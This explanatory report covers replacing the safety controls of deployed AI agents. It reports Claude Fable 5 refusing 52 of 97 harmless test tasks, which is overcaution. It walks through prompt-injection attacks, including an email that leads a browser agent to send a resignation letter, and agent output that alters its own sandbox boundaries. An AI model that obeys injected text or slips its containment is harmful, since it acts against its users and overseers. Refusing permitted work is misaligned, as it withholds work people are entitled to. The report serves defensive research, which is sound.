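# How long it takes to replace the safety architecture of AI agents already in use

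## What it means to replace the controls on AI agents already in use

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it and adjusting to the result until it completes the task or needs a decision from a person. Its control architecture consists of the parts of the system that decide what it may read and do, and that can check or stop it. Some weaknesses of agents lie in their design, and no patch to a single component removes them. The remedy is a retrofit, which means fitting a new control architecture to systems already in use. Engineers have retrofitted older technologies many times, occasionally within two years but more often over decades. Retrofitting AI agents would fall to several parties, because no single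 party controls a whole agent.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

An employee might ask an AI email assistant to go through unread messages, answer the routine ones and put meetings in the calendar. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides such a system into four components. The model interprets messages and drafts replies. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails, such as a rule that no message leaves the company without confirmation. The tools are the mail and calendar services. The environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and networks it can reach from there.

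Different people control these components. A model developer trains the model and decides when to replace it. Another company may write the agent software, including the harness. The agent often gets its tools through a tool server, a program that offers tools or data to agents, and a third party may run that server. The business that deploys the assistant chooses which mailboxes and folders it can access. The employee has some control too. In Anthropic's own applications, users can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Anthropic describes every component as a possible point of oversight, and warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a careless harness or an overly permissive tool. Whoever discovers a flaw may therefore control only one of the components that have to change.

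The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Before it, each pairing of an agent with a tool might need its own connection. With MCP, a mail provider writes one tool server, and any agent software that contains an MCP client can use it. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, that December, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026). The paper cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, fifteen months after the launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts. The foundation's maintainers decide what the specification contains, but they cannot force anyone to follow it. Much of the responsibility for safety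 also lies downstream of the specification, since it requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data.

### Bugs and architectural flaws

In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported a security flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The assistant waited for a click before it started certain built-in tasks, but did not check that the click came from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's mail. The flaw is serious, but it is an ordinary bug. The developer can block forged clicks by adding the missing check and shipping a new version, without changing the rest of the system.

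An architectural flaw is a weakness that follows from a system's design, so fixing individual failures doesn't prevent others of the same kind. The best-documented example in AI agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation if the passage contained an order to write something else. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed to how programmers built such services, by joining their own instruction and someone else's text into one string and sending it to the model.

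Agents are built the same way, with worse consequences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. An attack of this kind proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker sends the user an email. Its text directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.
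2. Later the user asks the agent for something harmless, an out-of-office reply.
3. The agent opens the inbox in the course of that task, and the harness adds the text of the messages to the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models take in text. Special markers label one stretch as coming from the user and another as coming from a tool, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and no separate mechanism enforces them.
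5. The model predicts what comes next from the sequence as a whole. If the attacker's sentence weighs in that prediction as a genuine instruction would, the output is a command to send the letter.
6. The harness carries out the command, because the agent has permission to send mail.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the user resigned and the out-of-office reply was never written. No part of the chain had malfunctioned the way the click check had.

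*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why the markers fail by looking at activity inside the models. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from a model's internal activity which marker had been used. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried the marker for tool output. In three of the models, the probe put the probability that this was user text at between 79 and 88 percent, which showed that style had overridden the marker. This measure of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.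 Ye and colleagues conclude that the cause is structural and that present defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this because databases distinguish commands from data. If the two are sent separately, the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and labels that mark outside text all try to add this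 distinction to a technology that lacks it.

He describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. If the confusion cannot be eliminated, the remaining option is to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. He recommends, for example, that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email loses access to sensitive tools. Where the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

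David C bases this argument on how current models work and presents its conclusion as very likely. Willison made a similar qualification in April 2023, when he judged that separate channels for instructions and data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, "on the current architecture" of language models. A different kind of model might avoid the problem, but it would still have to replace the models in agents that people already use.

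A more pressing objection is that ordinary training may make the retrofit unnecessary. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark on which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5, 5.5 percent against the preceding version, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios.

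Results that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 show how much such numbers depend on the attacker. A program built by the security firm Gray Swan to find successful injections against coding agents succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model, it succeeded in 90.93 percent of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. An extra layer that inspects the output of tools reduced the rate to 18.21 percent, but the program still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic reasonably regards the test as far more favourable to the attacker than real life, because the program had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. In browser tests with full safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, but those attacks had been developed against an older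 model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Training and filtering clearly prevent many attacks, but they have not eliminated the vulnerability, since a better attacker succeeded far more often without any change to the agent.

A missing control can also be an architectural problem. Suppose the email assistant sends its commands straight to the mail server, using a password that never expires, and nothing records them on the way. Nobody can see when it sends the wrong emails, and to stop it someone must find the machine it runs on or change the password. Adding a log file would be a patch, but adding a checkpoint that inspects every command from every agent, and can refuse it, is an architectural change because it alters how all the agents connect to all their tools.

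In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security foundation OWASP, called for controls of this sort: live monitoring, automatic containment, ways to stop an agent, and short-lived credentials. Fogel also gave examples of older controls that failed once the operator was an agent. Lists of permitted commands made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the closed environment meant to contain it.

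### The stages of a retrofit

The installed base is the set of systems in use that were built for the old design. A retrofit has to take them through seven stages.

| Stage | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The people able to change the design accept that the flaw lies there |
| Usable replacement | Someone has built a design that removes or contains the flaw and still does the work |
| Standard | The parties agree on a specification, so that parts from different makers fit together |
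| Implementation | Makers build the new design into their products and software libraries |
| Default use | New systems come with it unless someone chooses otherwise |
| Majority use | More than half of the installed base runs on it |
| Switch-off | Systems stop accepting the old design |

The stages can overlap, and a product may well ship before the standard is final. Between implementation and switch-off there is usually a period of dual support, when systems accept both the old and the new design. As a small example, MCP's specification moved to a new method for registering agent software with tool servers in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback. Dual support spares people a sudden break but leaves the old weakness exploitable. It also gives holdouts, the systems or operators still on the old design after most have moved, little reason to hurry. One way to measure the speed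 of the middle stages is the transition rate, which is the share of systems still on the old design that move in a given period.

Companies can disagree even about whether there is a flaw to fix. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software libraries pass the command that starts a local tool server to the operating system without checking it. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes a trusted configuration, and that the makers of the agent software should add safeguards. The two companies therefore disagree about whether MCP itself became due for a retrofit that month.

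How long a replacement took therefore depends on the stage from which one counts. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, switched off its original communication protocol on 1 January 1983, sixteen months after its successor, TCP/IP, was specified. But engineers had known since the early 1970s that the old protocol could not link different kinds of network, and counted from then, the change took about a decade.

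For prompt injection, the possible start dates for the retrofit span more than three years. Willison named the problem on 12 September 2022 and wrote four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, that he had no idea how to beat it reliably. In April 2023 he proposed a design that splits the work between two models. David C dates the first major publications on design-level remedies to 2025, beginning with work at Google and ETH Zurich that March. His warning for the NCSC followed in December. If most agents were running on a replacement design by December 2030, a date chosen only for illustration, the retrofit would have taken eight and a quarter years from the naming of the flaw, five and three-quarter years from the first of the 2025 designs, or five years from the NCSC's warning. Bucknall and colleagues found in October 2026 that the protocol specifications still lacked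 many critical security features, so the retrofit cannot yet be timed from a standard.

Counting from the earliest date, Willison's 2022 post, also mixes the time needed to migrate an installed base with time when people were still building it. MCP appeared 26 months after the post, so the tool servers that would now need changing did not exist at the start of the count. Estimating a new retrofit from a reference class, a set of past cases, requires measuring every case from the same stage.

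### Four groups of deployments

Who must act to replace the controls varies so much between deployments that a single duration for "AI agents" would mean little. Four groups of deployments cover most of the range, and the email assistant could belong to any of them.

Group (a) consists of agents inside one company's hosted product. The company runs the model and the harness, and customers use the result. After its tests of Atlas in 2025, OpenAI trained a more resistant model and rolled it out to all users of the product. Putting a new model in an existing control architecture is a smaller job than a retrofit, but a new harness could be rolled out the same way.

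Group (b) consists of business agents built on a provider's interface. A company's own programmers write the assistant, which sends requests to a model that the provider runs. The provider can improve or withdraw the model, but it cannot rewrite the company's harness or change the working habits that have formed around the assistant. If a new design prevents the assistant from sending email once it has read a stranger's message, someone at the company must decide who sends the email instead.

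Group (c) consists of independently run tool servers and clients that share a protocol, chiefly MCP. A change here often requires updates to both servers and clients. Under the fix proposed after OX Security's report, server developers would have had to publish a new kind of description file, and client developers would have had to require it. The fix would also have broken the way every existing server of the affected type starts.

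Group (d) consists of self-hosted agents and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The owner of such a system controls nearly all of it and has to do nearly all the work of replacing its safety architecture. A developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

Hosted products are managed systems, which a large provider updates for its customers. Self-hosted agents are owner-run, so each owner must update their own. Business agents combine a managed model with an owner-run harness, and most independent tool servers are owner-run. The groups depend on one another. A provider may rebuild its hosted email assistant in a week, but if the assistant uses a calendar server whose owner has not updated it, the provider must either keep accepting the old kind of connection or cut its customers off from their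 calendars.

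## Experiments on replacement designs and what they cost

A retrofit can't start until a replacement design exists. Since 2025, researchers have built several control architectures that stop nearly every prompt injection in the standard tests. Agents built this way usually complete fewer tasks than undefended ones and cost more to run. They work well when the user's request already determines which actions to take, but poorly when the agent has to read text from a third party to find out what to do.

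### CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in March 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short program that reads some messages, finds Bob's email address in them and tells him when a meeting starts. An email assistant built on CaMeL would handle this task as follows.

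1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It has seen no mail. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send Bob the time of the meeting.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them where the planning model cannot read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. If an attacker's text takes this model over, the worst it can do is return a wrong value.
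4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Bob's address inherits the label of the messages it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the action, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the action.

Under CaMeL, no message in the inbox can add a step to the program. The resignation-letter attack on OpenAI's browser agent would fail because the program would contain no step for writing to the chief executive. An attacker could still plant a false address for Bob. The labels are meant to catch this, but they record only where an address came from, so a false address and a genuine one from the same email would carry the same label. One sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids direct messages to any recipient taken from untrusted text, which would block the user's own request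 as well as the attack.

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which also kept successful attacks rare. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may account for some of the gap.

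Much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. Results with a second model were nearly the same (34 and 18), although the margins of error are wide with so few tasks. Planning in advance defeats many attacks without any checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would normally never contain. One odd exception was a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, including an attacker's.

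Planning in advance lowers an agent's success rate, though the loss shrinks as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With no policies, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL, running on the older GPT-4o, used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

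Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to convert, because the planning model cannot reliably predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a branch for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie banner. The average program grew to 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. An undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the computer-use benchmark's automatically graded tasks. The rebuilt agent completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 when it had five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57 percent of performance retained uses the five-attempt result, so it assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Token use rose by a factor of 1.88.

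CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. Untrusted data can still influence which of the prepared branches runs, and the extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent attackers from exploiting this. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL labels data. If a program leaves a value unchanged because an account balance is high, the unchanged value reveals something about the balance, yet CaMeL does not mark it as secret. CaMeL also treats tools' descriptions of themselves as trusted. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents a separate defence against poisoned descriptions, which raises token use to about 1.45 times that of an undefended agent.

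The protection can also fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first agent fetched the data from a database where the researchers had hidden an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separate channels.

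### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which stays closer to an ordinary agent. The model chooses one action at a time, but the system hides untrusted results from it. Each piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. If the agent derives data *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is the join of theirs, written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

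FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. The decision to take a consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a context free of untrusted text. A policy can require that every recipient of an outgoing message be an allowed reader.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model queries an isolated model, which can answer only yes or no, to find out whether there is a request. If there is, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker can cause a false yes, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry a new instruction. For some tasks, the planning model has to read the emails itself. From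 then on, FIDES treats the model's whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without its policy checks, and none succeeded with them after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle results column is for the undefended agent with labels and checks added but nothing hidden from the model.

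| AgentDojo suite | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent reads | Undefended agent | Same agent with label checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |

FIDES lost 16 points in the workspace suite and about 46 in the Slack and banking suites, where many more tasks depend on what the agent reads. Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because the model was confused about variables, and a better model helped with these. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

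FIDES does not stop a malicious email from distorting the summary of that email, and an observer may still learn something from the order in which the agent acts. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to agents that operate a screen, token use rose by a factor of 29.6 because the system resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

Microsoft's next design, PRUDENTIA, tells the model which labels and policies apply so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the fair comparison is with existing agents that ask a person before every consequential action. With GPT-5, such an agent completed 72.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks with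 unlimited approvals and 35.1 percent with none. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7 percent and FIDES 57.1 percent. This is the best evidence so far that a replacement could offer users fewer interruptions as well as safety.

The result depends on the model, however. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks than FIDES when neither could ask for approval. GPT-4o is also the only model with price estimates. Depending on the suite, an agent with plain label checks cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents per task, FIDES 1.5 to 3.3, and PRUDENTIA 3.9 to 6.3. PRUDENTIA needed about twice as many turns as the plain agent. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs and expect they could fall considerably. They also assume that the person who reviews an action or endorses an email will recognise an attack, but acknowledge that people who see many such requests start approving them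 without much thought.

RANDORI, Garby and colleagues' agent, comes close to removing the trade-off on the banking tasks. It tests its program on artificial data before running it on the real account, and the program can declare in advance that it will trust a particular file. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs with all checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent such attacks, because the user has told the agent to follow the file. Computer-checked proofs cover the software that enforces RANDORI's labels, but someone still has to label the data sources correctly.

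A usable replacement exists for work that the user's request fully determines. WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, consists almost entirely of such work, since its users only want to post a comment or upvote a post. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack in the benchmark without requesting approval, while 15 to 61 percent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, depending on the model and website. An assistant whose job is to act on incoming mail still has to ask a person, refuse some of the work or accept some risk.

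### Wrapping an existing agent or rebuilding it

An owner with a working agent can put a checking layer around it or rebuild it along the lines of CaMeL or FIDES. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose a checking layer in which a separate program, or sidecar, runs next to each agent and intercepts its tool calls, network requests, file access and messages to other agents. The sidecar can allow an action, refuse it, remove sensitive content or ask the user. Its rules come from a central system that the agent cannot alter. Ordinary code applies the clear-cut rules, while a second component judges requests whose acceptability depends on context. If that component relies on a language model, it can make mistakes.

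Much of the agent's code can stay as it is, but the owner has to block every way the agent can bypass the sidecar. For the email assistant, the owner would have to remove the permanent password it uses to log in to the mail server. Tran and colleagues offer a reference design to guide research, so its cost in practice is unknown.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that the software companies already use to decide who may do what usually judges each request separately. But an agent that has read a confidential file may need to lose the right to email outsiders for the rest of the session. Tallam's design keeps the existing software for single requests and adds a layer that tracks the session and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. In a prototype of the core, each decision took less than ten microseconds,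 which is negligible next to the time a model needs to respond. Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark. The layer also has to intervene at seven points in the agent's work, starting when the agent forms its plan. An agent that does not expose its plan would need internal changes, so adding the layer would begin to involve rebuilding the agent.

It is hard to tell from a product's name which of these changes its developers have made. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and three similar systems, including IronClaw, whose developers made security a primary goal, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper. According to Pirch and colleagues, developers build wrappers because retrofitting security into an existing agent is difficult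 and error-prone, and because users want the agent's many features. Yet all four systems put trusted and untrusted text into one model context and controlled access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed input. Established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, but a wrapper that leaves the shared context in place only limits the damage.

The undefended agent with label checks in the table above gives some idea of how wrapping affects performance. It is close to a wrapped agent, since its original loop stays intact. Once it has read a stranger's email, every consequential action fails the check. It completed far fewer tasks than FIDES in every suite except travel, where the policy allows many of the necessary tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. When a person could approve the blocked actions in the tests by Kolluri and colleagues,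 the agent with label checks completed as many tasks as it had without the checks. It also needed between a fifth and a third fewer approvals than an agent that asked about every consequential action. For a business whose staff already approve an agent's actions, wrapping looks like the easier way to start.

Rebuilding requires more changes to the surrounding software. A CaMeL planner writes code to process a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. The standard descriptions in both benchmarks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used lacked this, so the researchers added it by hand. They call this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools, and it is modest for one company with a dozen tools of its own. But for the tens of thousands of MCP servers, many separate owners would have to do it, or every company that uses their tools would.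 Agents that delegate to other agents must also send data separately from instructions, and the receiving agents must accept it in that form.

The agent also needs work. The screen-operating version of CaMeL completed 11 of 60 tasks in three attempts without special planning instructions, and 35 with them. Foerster and colleagues compare the engineering effort to that of building earlier agent frameworks of this kind.

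Teams introducing agents have faced a related choice between adapting their existing system and starting afresh. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025 and found seven factors that decide which option a team takes. Teams tend to adapt when they can attach new components through existing interfaces, when standards such as MCP are mature, when building, testing and releasing the software is simple, and when the system already supports the right kinds of interaction. They tend to start afresh when the old system cannot support the planning the agent needs, when the agent must work with a lot of autonomy, or when the system treats people, tools and models as entirely different things.

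These talks are about moving from conventional software to agents, so they apply to security retrofits only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a sidecar suits a modular system with clear interfaces, and that CaMeL will often require rebuilding the system because it changes how the agent plans. Speakers also said that some early deployments were unstable, and that teams then started with simple tasks and gave the agent more autonomy in stages. The study does not report how long either route took.

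Project NANDA, a group working on infrastructure for networks of agents, has considered whether to upgrade or replace the systems that run the internet as a whole. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) examines how billions of agents could find one another, prove their identity and have their credentials revoked quickly if something goes wrong. The Domain Name System, the internet's address book, can take up to a day to show a change everywhere, and revoking certificates takes longer than agents would require. One option is to upgrade these systems, for example by sending address changes to subscribers immediately. Another is to switch to new registries made for agents, with cryptographic proof of what each agent can do. The third is a hybrid that introduces the new system in phases.

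The paper's main precedent is the move from dial-up to broadband. Dial-up used the telephone network because it already reached most homes, but its limit of 56 kilobits per second held back new applications. Broadband spread once those applications created demand for it. The precedent is weaker for safer agents, because broadband customers could feel the difference in speed, while most of the safer designs tested so far do less than the agents they would replace. Encrypted web traffic, which the paper also mentions, is a better precedent because that upgrade kept the old foundation but still involved nearly everyone who built on it. The internet's layered design made it possible to add encryption to the existing web, but doing so still required new browsers, new servers and a worldwide system of certificates.

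### Costs outside the benchmarks

The experiments show how a finished design performs, but they leave out some of the work of adopting one. Costa and colleagues had to label AgentDojo's data themselves, and they marked as untrusted every field that one of the benchmark's attacks targeted. A company doesn't know in advance which fields will be attacked, so it must decide for each mailbox, folder and database who can write to it and who may read it, and keep those decisions up to date. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out security policies because any particular choice would have been arbitrary. A company would have to choose its policies, and the banking results suggest that the choice matters a great deal. AI can now speed up the rewriting of code, but someone with authority still has to make these decisions.

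An average success rate is also a poor guide to how an agent will perform in a particular business. FIDES with GPT-4o might fail on an extra one in six requests if most of them resemble the workspace tasks, or on nearly half if they resemble the banking tasks. Failures also vary in severity, since a missing calendar entry is a nuisance but a missing payment may breach a contract. The token counts don't translate directly into delay either. Kolluri and colleagues did not record elapsed time, and when an agent has to wait for approval, the time depends mostly on how soon somebody answers.

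The benefit of a new architecture is also becoming harder to measure. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent benchmark without any added defence, so a test like this would show an architecture's full drawbacks but little of its benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the limits of the test, since stronger attackers have succeeded against every leading model. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the setting resembled a security test.

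The largest gap in these results is that they don't show how long a replacement would take in practice. The researchers used simulated accounts that nobody depended on, so they did not have to retrain staff, keep an old agent running beside its replacement or wait for a supplier to update a tool.

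## Economic models of how secure replacements spread

A safer design can work well and still go unused. A company that rebuilds its email assistant has to pay for the work, retrain its staff and perhaps accept an assistant that completes fewer tasks. Some of the benefit goes to other people, and some arrives only after other companies have rebuilt their assistants too. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, first for computers and later for internet security. Their models help to predict which owners will replace their systems first and what would persuade the rest, but not how many years replacement will take.

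### Why owners keep the old design

Leaving a system usually costs more than its purchase price suggests. Saloner (1988) explained in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* that companies that bought a computer then adapted their accounting to it, wrote their own programs for it and trained workers in skills specific to it. These switching costs gave the supplier a large advantage over its rivals. Businesses that deploy agents build up similar switching costs as they write instructions, connect tools and learn which tasks the agents can do unsupervised.

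Network effects also keep users attached to existing products. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. Saloner described how a large installed base attracts software, which attracts more users, who attract more software. MCP has benefited in the same way, since a tool server is worth writing when most agents can connect to it. Farrell and Klemperer find in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition between incompatible networks tends to produce a single winner, after which newcomers struggle to enter the market. A safer rival to MCP would face this difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues consider direct competition probably infeasible, partly because many potential backers of a rival already support MCP. A safer design therefore has a better chance of being adopted as a new version of MCP.

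*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when a migration has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility, because they leave a full network for a nearly empty one. This can cause "excess inertia", where users keep the old standard even though switching would benefit them as a group. A migration can also gain too much momentum once enough users have left and those who remain are stranded. Announcing a product early can sometimes decide the outcome, because people who expect a new standard may stop investing in the old one.

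Inertia also depends on what owners know about each other. Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard. The last firm would switch if all the others had. The firm before it knows this and can switch safely, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. This reasoning fails when firms are unsure whether the others want the change. Communication can then help, but it does not always solve the problem.

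The person who could prevent an attack is often not the one who suffers from it. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that incentives are becoming as important as technical design. The blog post *The economics of information security* (2007) summarises their standard example, fraud at cash machines. American rules made banks liable for the losses, which gave them a reason to secure their systems. British banks lacked this incentive because the rules left the losses with customers, though the UK later reversed its position. Agents create similar mismatches. If an attacker makes a company's assistant send malicious emails to the company's clients, the clients bear much of the damage, while the owner of the poorly secured tool server that let the attacker in may bear none.

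### A threshold, and how to remove it

In Ozment and Schechter's model, from *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), an owner adopts a security technology once its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit never falls as others adopt. If the cost would exceed the benefit for the earliest adopters, nobody adopts, even when everyone would gain from adopting together.

Suppose that 1,000 companies run agents that pass work to one another, and that moving to a new control architecture costs each company 10. A company that moves alone gets a benefit of 4, because its own agent becomes harder to hijack. It gets up to 12 more, in proportion to the share *x* of the other companies that have moved, because it can trust what their agents send. A company therefore moves when

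4 + 12*x* ≥ 10, or *x* ≥ 0.5.

In one economic model, no company switches to the secure replacement until half of them have. Each company would gain 6 if all of them switched, but the first to switch would lose 6.

| Share of others that have moved | Benefit | Net gain from moving | Net gain with a subsidy or liability of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| 25% | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 6 |
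| 100% | 16 | 6 | 12 |

Moving costs a company 10, and the first company to move gains a benefit of only 4, so a subsidy of 6 lets it break even. A liability of 6 for companies that stay on the old design has the same effect on the decision, because a company that moves avoids paying it. Under either policy, later companies gain by moving, so the threshold disappears.

A subsidy of 6 for all 1,000 companies costs the government 6,000. If it knew each company's costs exactly, it could spend only about 1,500 by lowering the subsidy as more companies move and ending it once half have moved, because the rest would then follow without it. Under liability, each company pays for its own migration.

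Ozment and Schechter describe other ways to get past an adoption threshold. A government can require enough users to adopt the technology that the rest follow. Designers can bundle it with something people already want. A large organisation may adopt it for the internal benefit, or a coalition can agree to adopt it together. In the example, a requirement or a coalition would have to cover 500 companies.

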